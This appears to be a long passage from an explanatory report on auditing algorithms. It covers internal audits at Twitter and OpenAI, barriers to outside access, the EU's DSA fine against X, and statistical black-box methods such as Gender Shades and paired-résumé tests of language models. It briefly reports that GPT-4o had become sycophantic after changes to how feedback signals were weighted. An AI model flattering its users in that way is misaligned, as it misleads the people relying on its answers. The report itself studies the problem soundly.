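During reflection, the auditors and engineers agree on a plan. They could retrain the detector on more varied faces, ask customers to opt in on the screen, switch the automatic trigger off by default and explain how the booth stores images. They could also treat a smile as a pose for the camera and make no claims about emotion. Once the engineers have made these changes, Company X could approve the booth, but Raji and colleagues suggest that the company may have to delay or cancel the child-abuse tool.

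The auditors compile the records into an *algorithmic design history file* that should let a later reader reconstruct the main decisions. This idea also comes from the medical device industry, where manufacturers must keep such a file and update its risk assessment as they discover new risks.

Raji and colleagues ask how similar a detector's performance across groups must be to be acceptable, but they don't answer. They suggest that the field could develop risk thresholds like those in safety engineering. Until it does, a company that hasn't set a threshold before testing may negotiate one after seeing the results, with a launch date approaching. Auditors also have no veto under this procedure. They present their findings to the company's leaders, who decide whether to launch.

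### What insiders can see

Employees can test a product before anyone outside the company knows it exists. They can also interview its engineers and read records of how people use it after launch.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests the company's models against its written rules, which call for objectivity. The researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each with versions from five political perspectives. They defined five kinds of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side of an issue. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model graded the answers from 0 (unbiased) to 1. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, and emotionally charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones.

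An outsider could run a similar test. But OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, which only an insider, or someone with the company's permission, could do. It estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, though, and OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. If 1% of responses were political, almost 1% of those could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%.

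Insiders also have a better chance of tracing a problem to its cause. Outsiders could see that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, but it was OpenAI that attributed the change to the weighting of feedback signals.

### Twitter's audit of its image cropping

Companies seldom publish an internal audit in enough detail for others to check, but Twitter, now called X, published one in 2021. Since 2018, it had used a machine-learning model to decide which part of a photograph to show in users' timelines. The model gave each point in an image a *saliency* score, a prediction of how strongly it would attract people's gaze, and the software centred the crop on the point with the highest score. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the crop showed a white person and left out a Black person. Others complained that the cropping favoured women's bodies over their faces.

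Twitter had tested the model before launch. Its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes how staff combined two faces in one image and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point, repeating this 200 times for each pair of demographic groups. They found no racial or gender bias. The company did not publish the test at the time, which it later called an oversight.

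A sample of 200 was too small. Even if a model has no preference, chance can easily shift the result of such a test by up to seven percentage points either way, so staff would probably have missed a real preference of four points.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, used 10,000 pairs for each comparison. They collected photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database, and sorted them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they repeatedly drew one photograph at random from each, placed the two side by side and recorded which one the model favoured. A model with no preference would favour each group 50% of the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) summarises the main differences from 50%, which give the following shares and ratios:

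| Comparison | Favoured group | Share of pairs | Ratio of the lower share to the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% | 0.72 |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% | 0.85 |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% | 0.75 |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% | 0.92 |

Yee and colleagues define disparate impact as a ratio that falls below 1 by more than some tolerance, which they don't specify. They treat any share above 51% as statistically significant evidence that the model favours a group in their data. Under the four-fifths benchmark used in hiring, the model would fail on sex but pass on race overall, although complaints about race had helped prompt the audit. It would also fail for white women and Black women, which the overall comparison by race doesn't show.

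The margin of error, one percentage point either way, covers only chance in drawing the pairs, not the choice of photographs. The data contained 213 photographs of white women, so each appeared about 47 times in a comparison of 10,000 pairs. A different collection might have given noticeably different results, and celebrity portraits are probably not typical of what people post.

The auditors could also examine the saliency scores behind the crops. When they scored each photograph separately and compared the highest scores, the preference for women remained, but the preference for white men over Black men reversed and the preference for white women over Black women shrank. The rest of the combined image therefore affected the racial gap. One possible reason is that most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out more. Yee and colleagues call this speculative,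 and they did not investigate whether the eye-tracking data used in training also contributed.

Yee and colleagues were more confident that the cropping rule made small differences worse. Even if two faces have almost equal scores, a rule that picks the highest score will choose the same face every time. When many people share the photograph, every preview shows that person and leaves out the other. The researchers call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for choosing the option with the highest value.

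The auditors examined 100 photographs of women and 100 of men to investigate complaints about how previews cropped women's bodies. No more than three crops in either group missed the head, and those usually centered on something like a number on a sports shirt. The auditors were still concerned, because a user who sees a woman's torso in a preview doesn't know that the software selected a number, and the image can demean her anyway. More generally, they argued that equal percentages across groups would not let people decide how to present themselves.

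This argument extended the audit from whether the model treated groups equally to whether Twitter should use a model for cropping at all. In May 2021, the company began showing all users standard-sized photographs in full. The audit may have supported the change but was not its only cause, since Twitter had promised in October 2020, before the results were available, to rely less on automatic cropping.

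### Conflicts of interest and possible remedies

Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors find it hard to stay objective because they share their employer's interests. They also warn that an audit can turn into "reputation management". According to Verma and colleagues, outside stakeholders and the public do not see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

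The usual remedy is to separate the auditors from the people who build and sell the product. Raji and colleagues call for a separate governance structure, because a team that pursues accuracy or profit may not notice an ethical failure. They point to internal financial auditing, in which auditors normally have unrestricted access to people and records, and the head of internal audit decides how much evidence is needed. At Twitter, two of the three auditors came from the company's ethics team, but the third belonged to a research team that improves its models.

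A separate team still needs time and staff. More than 120 of the 161 studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues describe companies giving responsible AI work less priority than other AI development. Teams often have to work within product developers' budgets and deadlines, and managers push back when checks would delay a launch. Some staff fear that their work is becoming a box-ticking exercise. Start-ups usually have even fewer resources for this work. These conditions make it hard to follow Raji and colleagues' procedure, which they describe as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

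The review also found progress. In studies from before 2023, fairness testing often depended on a single enthusiastic employee or a public scandal. More recent studies describe regular testing procedures, internal audits and oversight boards. Most of the evidence comes from interviews in which staff describe their own companies' practices, and five of the review's nine authors work for Microsoft. But Microsoft's researchers have little obvious reason to exaggerate the neglect, so the finding about priorities seems fairly robust.

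Some companies now divide the work among specialists. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) includes interviews with four practitioners who work at or with the same e-commerce platform. One tests products for safety before release and follows up on the findings through tickets and quarterly reports. Another compares systems with the company's policy and grades the severity of failures. Four people are too few to represent the industry, but their jobs show that different employees can test a system and judge the results.

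A company can also skew an audit through its choice of criteria. OpenAI's study of political bias counts a model's refusal to answer as bias only if the company's own rules do not justify it. If those rules told the model to avoid too many political questions, the study would not count the refusals as a problem. The company also wrote the reference answers it used to check the grader. Deng and colleagues describe a cruder form, in which staff run every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what each one measures, then pick some of them to declare a model fair.

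Publishing the method lets outsiders challenge such choices. Guo and Wolfe describe how OpenAI checked the grading instructions in its internal test of the Model Spec. For each prompt, the researchers wrote hypothetical answers, had people label them compliant or non-compliant, and investigated any case where the automated grader's verdict differed. They also reported that the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored two points lower than GPT-5 Thinking, which complied in 89% of cases. Because OpenAI released the evaluation suite, others can inspect it and write harder prompts, but they still cannot verify how the company used the results when deciding what to release.

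A design history file could help with that, if outsiders can obtain it. A company may keep the file private or choose which parts to publish, although some AI laboratories now let outside evaluators review their internal risk reports. An outside firm hired to do the audit also has a conflict of interest, because it depends on the company's fees. Deng and colleagues found that staff often cite current or expected regulation when they ask managers to invest in responsible AI. Some of the studies they reviewed recommend whistleblower programmes for cases in which internal complaints fail.

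Even voluntary disclosure can be valuable if it comes early enough. In 2021, Twitter released the code for its new cropping test so that others could repeat it. If it had also published its original test when it launched the model in 2018, a statistician could have pointed out the small sample two years before users complained.

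## Why outside auditors are usually refused access to the system itself

Outsiders seldom get to read a platform's code unless the company chooses to release it, as Twitter did with its cropping code. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms and found only one that inspected source code. That audit covered 59 open-source mobile news apps, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), so the review contains no case of outside researchers reading code that a company keeps closed.

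Most of the other studies recorded what platforms displayed. In 87 of them, researchers used *scraping*, the automatic copying of data from web pages, without imitating any particular kind of user. In 48 they imitated users with particular characteristics, and in 32 they collected data from volunteers. Platforms ran three of the studies themselves.

Urman and colleagues counted only systems that the public can use directly, which excludes systems such as police facial recognition. Outside that group, some institutions cooperate. *Access Denied* (2025) mentions a joint audit of the Danish government's model for predicting long-term unemployment, and a hospital that helped researchers find and correct racial discrimination in a model assigning patients to health programmes. The count also doesn't show how often companies refused, because some researchers never ask. Cen and Alur point out that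 independent auditors sometimes don't tell the company about an audit, and so get minimal access.

Auditors in other fields depend less on a company's goodwill. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health care and other fields, and found that all of them gave auditors some way to reach confidential information, such as a right to enter a facility and inspect its records. Most people who audit algorithms have no such right, and some laws explicitly protect secrecy. California's privacy act, for instance, states that its section on risk assessments does not require a business to "divulge trade secrets". Developers can therefore usually refuse access, sometimes for good reasons.

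### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Cen and Alur suggest that a commercial AI system's most valuable trade secret is its training procedure, including the objective developers optimised and how they chose among candidate models. A rival who knew these details could skip much of the trial and error, so a company has good reason not to publish them.

A company can normally share a trade secret with an auditor under a duty of confidentiality without losing it, just as it shares secrets with employees and suppliers. Trade secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold facts that would not help a competitor build the product, such as its error rates for different groups.

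Facebook's news feed is an example of the harm secrecy can do. Cen and Alur write that around 2017 the company's ranking formula gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Its data scientists found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor bound to confidentiality could have questioned the formula in 2017 without revealing it to competitors.

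Confidentiality terms can also hide too much. Raji, Xu and colleagues warn that companies may use a nondisclosure agreement to conceal an auditor's findings. A narrower agreement would keep the formula secret but let the auditor publish the conclusions. Facebook's auditor could then have reported that the ranking favoured posts that made people angry, without revealing the weights.

Someone also has to check whether a claim of secrecy is genuine. Bekavac and Mayer studied the recommender code that X has published and found that it relied on models, lists and settings missing from the release. They could not tell whether trade secrecy or security justified each omission. A regulator who could see the missing parts would be better able to judge.

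The weights of a large model raise a harder problem, because a thief only has to copy a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recover the copy. This risk is a good reason not to send an auditor the weights, but a much weaker reason to forbid tests on weights that stay on the developer's computers.

One proposed safeguard against theft is a secure facility, where the auditor works on machines with no internet connection and staff check what leaves the building. Another is a *structured query interface*, software that lets the auditor request specific operations without downloading the model. The auditor might ask for the activations produced by 500 prompts, while the developer logs the requests and limits their number. Neither safeguard removes the risk, because each additional person with access could steal the model or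 be targeted by someone who wants to. Both also let the developer see what the auditor is investigating. The risk of theft doesn't apply if the developer has already published the weights.

### Privacy and gaming

Chatbot logs and medical records contain information that people disclosed in confidence. Cen and Alur note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls for data processing measures, including audits, to be "appropriate, necessary and proportionate". An auditor who needs only error rates should not receive patients' names. A company can remove identifying details, or let the auditor run calculations on the company's computers and take away only the totals. Privacy does not justify withholding code that contains no personal data, or refusing tests that use fictitious people.

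Some audits cannot use anonymous data. For example, a researcher studying how a platform treats election candidates' posts needs to know who wrote them. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, accept that the right safeguards for such cases are still an open question. But they criticize X for raising confidentiality objections to giving researchers data while selling equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

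Companies also worry that people will game a system once they know how it works. Spammers who know what a filter detects can avoid it. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) counts Reddit among the most transparent companies in its field, but Reddit still keeps parts of its code closed to prevent abuse. The reaction to X's code suggests that the worry is realistic. Bekavac and Mayer found that commentary on the code's 2025 update consisted largely of informal posts that tried to reverse-engineer the recommender or help people reach a bigger audience.

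The risk of gaming is a reason to keep a spam filter's thresholds from the public while they are in use, but not from an auditor who has promised secrecy. The company can also change the thresholds before the auditor publishes. Some gaming is harmless. Job applicants who learn that a hiring tool rewards a relevant qualification may earn it. If they learn that it rewards the word "leadership", they will just add the word, but the employer ought to know that the tool is so easy to fool.

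### Liability and cost

Companies also refuse access to limit their legal risk, though they are probably less keen to say so in public. Regulators and plaintiffs can use an audit that finds discrimination as evidence, and a company that has read the report can no longer plead ignorance. Fines under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

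A company can reasonably ask to see a draft, correct factual errors and repair a security flaw before the auditor publishes. Confidentiality terms could allow a fixed delay for this, such as 90 days. But the company's liability comes from what the system does to people, and those people have a strong claim to know. Lawmakers could offer leniency to companies that open their systems and fix what auditors find, although people already harmed might find it harder to win compensation.

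Deeper access also takes a lot of work on both sides. X's published recommender code has roughly 615,000 lines across dozens of services, and Bekavac and Mayer considered it unrealistic to read the code from the bottom up. The developer has to pay engineers to answer questions and staff to run any secure facility. Cen and Alur add that auditors can use one black-box test on many systems but have to adapt an inspection of the internals to each one.

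Cost is a fair reason to reserve deep audits for systems that could do serious harm. Other fields already ration inspections, and Raji, Xu and colleagues found that public agencies with limited capacity tend to inspect in response to complaints or signs of risk. Black-box queries usually require little from the developer, so cost is a poor reason to refuse them. Once a developer has built a secure interface for one auditor, others can use it too.

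Most of these objections apply to publishing a system or letting copies of it leave the premises. An auditor rarely needs either, so the objections are a better argument for controlled access than for refusal.

### When a vendor holds the code

Even an organisation that welcomes an audit may be unable to give auditors access to its system, because a vendor keeps the code and weights on its own servers. For example, one hiring platform in Barcelona relied on matching logic that the vendor kept secret.

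New York City's bias audit law makes employers responsible for the audit, though they may never have seen the code. The city's rules partly avoid this problem by basing the audit on records of the tool's past use, which an employer is more likely to have. An auditor can calculate selection rates from those records but cannot learn why the tool selects one applicant over another.

Public bodies also buy software and may know little about how it works. *Access Denied* criticises government agencies that promote transparency but fail to document their own use of algorithms. An agency that has neither the code nor documentation can give an auditor little more than the system's results.

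The best time for a customer to negotiate access is before signing the contract. Raji, Xu and colleagues suggest that public bodies buying AI may need audits to check that the vendor has met the contract's terms. A contract could let the customer's auditor inspect the code on the vendor's premises and require the vendor to supply its test results. A national health service may be able to insist on such terms, but a firm with 30 employees probably can't.

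### Obstacles to testing from outside

An auditor without access to the internals can still submit inputs and record outputs, but companies can obstruct this too. Many websites' terms of service forbid fake accounts, automated data collection or both. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) examines the risks, mainly under French law. It concludes that auditors need a right to audit, granted by law or by the platform, because without one they may face prosecution regardless of what they find.

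The evidence may also fail in court. If a flight-booking site says that it ranks flights by price, an auditor can prove a violation with a single example of an expensive flight listed above a cheaper one. If the site says only that it ranks flights by "relevance", the auditor has to submit many invented searches and build a model of how the ranking probably works. Le Merrer and colleagues expect courts to give such a model little weight, so they think it is more useful for whistleblowing. Some tests also require real personal data, such as résumés found online, and a judge may reject the results if the auditor had no right to use that data.

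In the United States, researchers worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that also makes it a crime to exceed authorised access to a computer. Sandvig, Karahalios and others sued the government in 2016, arguing that the Act threatened their research into online discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington, DC, considered a plan to test job websites with fictitious profiles. The judge held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act, so the plan was not criminal under it, and dismissed the case as moot.

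The ruling gives researchers limited protection. Other courts do not have to follow a district court, and the judge did not decide whether the Constitution protects such research. A company can still close an auditor's accounts or sue for breach of contract, and the ruling does not permit anyone to bypass a password. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to search. That makes prosecution for breaking terms of service less likely, but the justices left open whether limits set by contracts or policies can count under the Act.

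A company can sometimes stop an outside audit without going to court. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, write that Facebook threatened AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, in 2021. The group had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded which posts Instagram showed them. Facebook objected that this broke its terms and collected data about people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch, where Marsh now works, shut the project down that summer, so no court ruled on the objection.

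Platforms can also detect and block scrapers, or close the *application programming interface* (API) through which other software requests their data. Twitter ran a free data access programme for researchers, but under Elon Musk, X dismantled it and steered rejected applicants towards paid access.

### The European Commission's decision against X

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: deceptive blue checkmarks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to research. The obstacles to research accounted for €40 million of the fine.

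The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give eligible researchers prompt access to publicly visible data. The researchers must use the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections. The dispute with X did not concern its code or users' private messages.

For five months after this duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none, according to Marsh and Seiling. X mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. It repeatedly took more than a month to answer applicants but gave them two weeks to answer its questions. In May 2024, its acceptance rate was 4.7%. That figure may not be typical, because most of the others were blacked out in the copy of the Commission's decision that a US House of Representatives committee released in January 2026.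 The Commission has since published the decision itself, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*.

X had also interpreted eligibility narrowly, turning away researchers based outside the EU and expecting projects to deal "directly and exclusively" with risks there. The Commission rejected both conditions. For example, an American researcher studying election manipulation in many countries could qualify if the work helped people understand the risk to elections in the EU. The Commission added that researchers seeking public data do not need to belong to an institution.

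X's terms of service banned scraping. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), X replied that it did not prohibit scraping by qualified researchers, that it had legitimate reasons to forbid indiscriminate scraping, and that the DSA allows platforms to ban it. The Commission found that a contractual ban on independent collection contradicts the DSA. Marsh and Seiling take this to mean that eligible researchers can scrape without asking first. But if X blocks them, they have to contact the company and show that they qualify.

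In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the breaches. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes free access for eligible researchers, faster screening and new terms that do not forbid them to scrape public data. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent external audit of the changes. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had considered the plan insufficient, partly because of the audit arrangements. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X has promised only to remove the contractual ban, so it could still use technical measures to stop researchers from scraping.

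X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Their case is the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach that court, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). On 24 September 2026, the US government applied to join the case on their side. The EU replied the next day that it was "ready to defend" the fine, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine after U.S. seeks to join* (2026). The US objections concern the Commission's authority over US companies and its decision to hold Musk personally liable. If the court annulled the fine on those grounds, it might never rule on whether a platform can forbid researchers from scraping public data.

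## How outsiders test a system through its inputs and outputs

An outsider who gets past these obstacles can submit inputs to a system, or collect inputs that other people have submitted, and record the outputs. The auditor then uses statistics to estimate how the whole system behaves from a limited number of examples.

### The formal set-up

The system is a function *f* that takes an input *x*, such as a résumé, and returns an output *f*(*x*), such as "interview" or "reject". The auditor does not know *f* but can collect *N* pairs of inputs and outputs. Cen and Alur write the audit criterion as a function *g* that assigns a number to the whole system. The system complies if *g*(*f*) is zero or less.

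The imaginary résumé software from the first section had to recommend men and women at rates no more than two percentage points apart. For that criterion:

*g*(*f*) = |men's rate − women's rate| − 0.02

With rates of 30% and 24%, *g*(*f*) is 0.04, so the software fails. But those rates came from 1,000 pairs of résumés, and nobody knows the rates for all the résumés the software could receive. The 0.04 is therefore only an estimate, which depends on the choice of résumés.

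Other criteria, such as the flight-booking site's promise to rank by price, apply to every input, so an auditor could prove compliance only by trying them all. Le Merrer and colleagues point out that this is rarely feasible. For example, a small colour image contains about 150,000 numbers, and an auditor may be able to make only a few hundred queries. If 500 randomly chosen searches reveal no violation, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.6% of searches chosen this way would reveal one.

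### How many inputs are enough

Suppose a screening tool selects 72 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men. The selection rates are 36% and 50%, so the impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) is 0.72, below the four-fifths benchmark of 0.80. Another 400 applicants from the same population would probably give a slightly different ratio.

To measure this uncertainty, statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of the ratio, because its sampling error is roughly symmetrical. If the selection rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the standard error of the logarithm is:

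SE = √[(1 − *p*₁) ÷ (*n*₁*p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*n*₂*p*₂)]

For this tool, the calculation goes as follows:

- The standard error is √(0.64 ÷ 72 + 0.50 ÷ 100), or 0.118.
- The logarithm of 0.72 is −0.329. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from −0.560 to −0.098.
- Converting back from logarithms gives an interval from 0.57 to 0.91.

The true ratio could therefore be above 0.80. With 2,000 applicants per group and the same selection rates, the standard error falls to 0.037 and the interval runs from 0.67 to 0.77, which excludes 0.80. About 960 applicants per group would be just enough to exclude 0.80.

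The conclusion an auditor should draw from the smaller sample depends on who has the burden of proof. A sample of 200 applicants per group is too small to overturn a presumption that the tool complies, and also too small to overturn a presumption that it doesn't. Cen and Alur observe that a presumption of compliance gives companies a reason to hand over as little data as possible. New York City's rules for hiring tools call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify the presumption. This omission matters because a significant result can only reject a presumption. If the auditor presumes compliance and the tool is fair, no amount of data will provide a significant confirmation.

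The formula also accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the applicants are a random sample of the people the auditor wants to know about, and the common ways of collecting inputs differ in how close they come to this.

| Method | What the auditor controls | What the auditor can infer | Resemblance to real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct queries and scraping | The inputs | How the system responds to those inputs | High only if users submit similar inputs |
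| Sock puppets | An account's profile and activity | How the platform treats such an account | Moderate, since scripts don't behave quite like people |
| Paired inputs | Everything except one attribute | Whether the attribute changes the output | Often low, since real people differ in many ways at once |
| Donated data | Almost nothing | What the volunteers received | High for the volunteers, who may be unusual |
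| Purchased advertisements | The advertisement, budget, timing and target audience | How the platform distributes the advertisement | High, since real users see it |

### Direct queries and scraping

The simplest method is to submit a list of inputs and save the results. Le Merrer and colleagues describe a program that visits websites, clicks nothing, and checks whether each site has stored a cookie recording the visitor's consent to data collection. In another audit, researchers submitted 62 keywords to several search engines to compare the diversity of the sources they returned. The cookie test needs no sample of users, because a site should never record consent that a visitor hasn't given. The search engine comparison, however, might give different results with other keywords.

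Auditors can also choose each input based on earlier answers. Cen and Alur expect this to make violations easier to detect at the same rate of false alarms. However, the results no longer show how common the violations are. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for everyday situations in which a language model made different choices when playing people of different races, genders or political views. If a scenario produced no clear difference, their system could generate a replacement, up to three times. They collected 506 scenarios with a difference and warn against treating that number as an estimate of how often such bias occurs.

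### Gender Shades

The best-known audit by direct query tested software that labels a photographed face as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) suspected that existing test collections hid errors because most of the people in them had light skin (86% in one collection). The researchers assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which they grouped into lighter and darker.

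In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The last column of the table comes from *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which repeated the test in August 2018.

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
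| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |

The overall error rates in 2017 were 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM, which a vendor might have presented as good enough for everyone. Chance cannot explain the differences between groups. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7%, which was 34 percentage points higher than its rate for lighter-skinned men. The collection included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the margin of error on the 34.7% is about six points.

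Picture quality was a more plausible explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and showed people with a wide range of skin types. The services still misclassified between 24% and 36% of the darker-skinned women. This makes picture quality an unlikely cause, but it does not show that skin colour was the only one. The researchers suggest that certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender may also have been rare in the training data.

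The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. All three companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about 190. IBM and Microsoft said their improvements came partly from more varied training data, though outsiders could not check this claim.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's service misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%. These error rates were similar to those of the named companies before the audit, which suggests that public naming had an effect. But nobody measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so it's impossible to say whether they improved less than the others.

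IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the auditors found 17.0%. IBM counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, so a customer who used every answer would have seen many more mistakes.

### Sock puppets

Sock puppets, which are accounts an auditor creates with chosen characteristics, are useful when a system's output depends on who is using it. A script browses or searches from each account in a set way, and the auditor records what the system shows each account. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes an earlier experiment of this kind, in which Google accounts registered as female received fewer advertisements related to high-paying jobs than accounts registered as male.

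That experiment could not show whether Google's algorithm was responsible. Other advertisers might have outbid the job advertisers to reach women, for instance. Auditors can measure ordinary variation between accounts by running several with identical profiles. If two "female" accounts differ as much as a "female" and a "male" one, the auditor has found no evidence of different treatment.

The same approach can show how a system's behaviour varies by time and place. Researchers used several smartphones to record Uber's prices, waiting times and available cars, then built statistical models to predict the price multiplier for the next five minutes. Each phone was shown what a customer in the same place would have seen, so the test was closer to real use than most tests with sock puppets, which lack social connections and may click on links faster than a person would.

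### Paired inputs

Testing software with paired inputs extends the audit studies of the 1960s and 1970s. Auditors can send a language model far more pairs than researchers could mail to employers, without taking up recruiters' time.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models with details from about 6,000 real US job postings. They created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each job. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They asked each model, in the role of a hiring manager, to answer "yes" or "no" to inviting the candidate to a phone interview. They presented one candidate at a time so that the model could not compare the two.

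The researchers obtained 24,024 complete pairs per model. Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs and favoured the white candidate in 953 of them and the Black candidate in 443. The gap in interview rates is therefore:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from 1.8 to 2.4 points. The researchers calculated it by resampling whole job postings because the four pairs for each job were not independent. If names had made no difference, the 1,396 split decisions should have divided about evenly, and a division as uneven as 953 to 443 would be extremely unlikely.

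None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results were no longer significant after correction for the number of models tested. The other four, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods first reversed the bias and then reduced it. The results for individual models are strong, but the study includes only one model from before 2024, so its evidence for a trend across generations is weak.

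A later audit, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), found less evidence of bias. The researchers gave five recent models matched job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. Without the correction, about two of the 36 would look significant by chance even if there were no bias.

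A null result like this is useful only if the test could have detected a bias. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in some of the triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not distinguish disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero, so they can rule out large biases more confidently than small ones.

They also found that a perfectly matched comparison can be uninformative. The models ranked four cases equal when the only difference was a name, a hobby or a neighbourhood. The researchers therefore spread the names across applications of varying quality, balanced so that no group had better applications overall. The candidate listed first gained about 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect they measured. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models with 210 résumés and also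 found little or no bias by name, but when they asked the models to choose between two résumés, the order affected the choice. An auditor can deal with this by submitting each pair in both orders.

An audit's findings also depend on which outputs it examines. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries, recommend jobs and write a short assessment for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. All five models gave the male versions higher average salary estimates, by between 1.0% and 2.8%. The recommended jobs also often changed between versions, but tilted only slightly towards managerial jobs for men. An employer who checked only the job recommendations for bias could have missed the pay gap.

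However, the male versions also included words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in these ways. When the descriptions were identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Much of the original gap therefore came from the descriptions. Combining several cues makes a résumé more realistic but makes it harder to tell which one caused the difference.

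*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, warns that names associated with a race also suggest social class. Its medical cases had another problem, which carefully matching the pairs could not fix. The test asked models whether to escalate a patient, but a clinician who reviewed the cases objected that triage assigns priorities and does not turn patients away.

Paired inputs can also help one person challenge a decision. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, queries the system twice per candidate, once with their real details and once with protected characteristics and their close proxies changed, then checks whether the decision flips. This test cannot detect discrimination through a characteristic the auditor didn't think to change, such as a postcode that indicates race.

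### Data donated by real users

Auditors can ask real users to share what they see instead of simulating them. Diakopoulos considers this donated data more convincing than simulated data because it comes from real people, and notes that it is harder for a company to dispute. AlgorithmWatch's volunteers, for example, had Instagram accounts with years of activity, which a new sock puppet could not easily reproduce.

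The auditor gives up control in exchange. If women among the volunteers see more posts about childcare than men do, the platform may have assumed they were interested, or the women may follow more parents. An extension that also recorded the posts the platform could have shown but didn't would help separate these explanations. Volunteers are also seldom typical users. People who install a research tool probably care more than most about how platforms treat them, and recruiting more volunteers like them would not correct this bias.

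### Experiments with purchased advertisements

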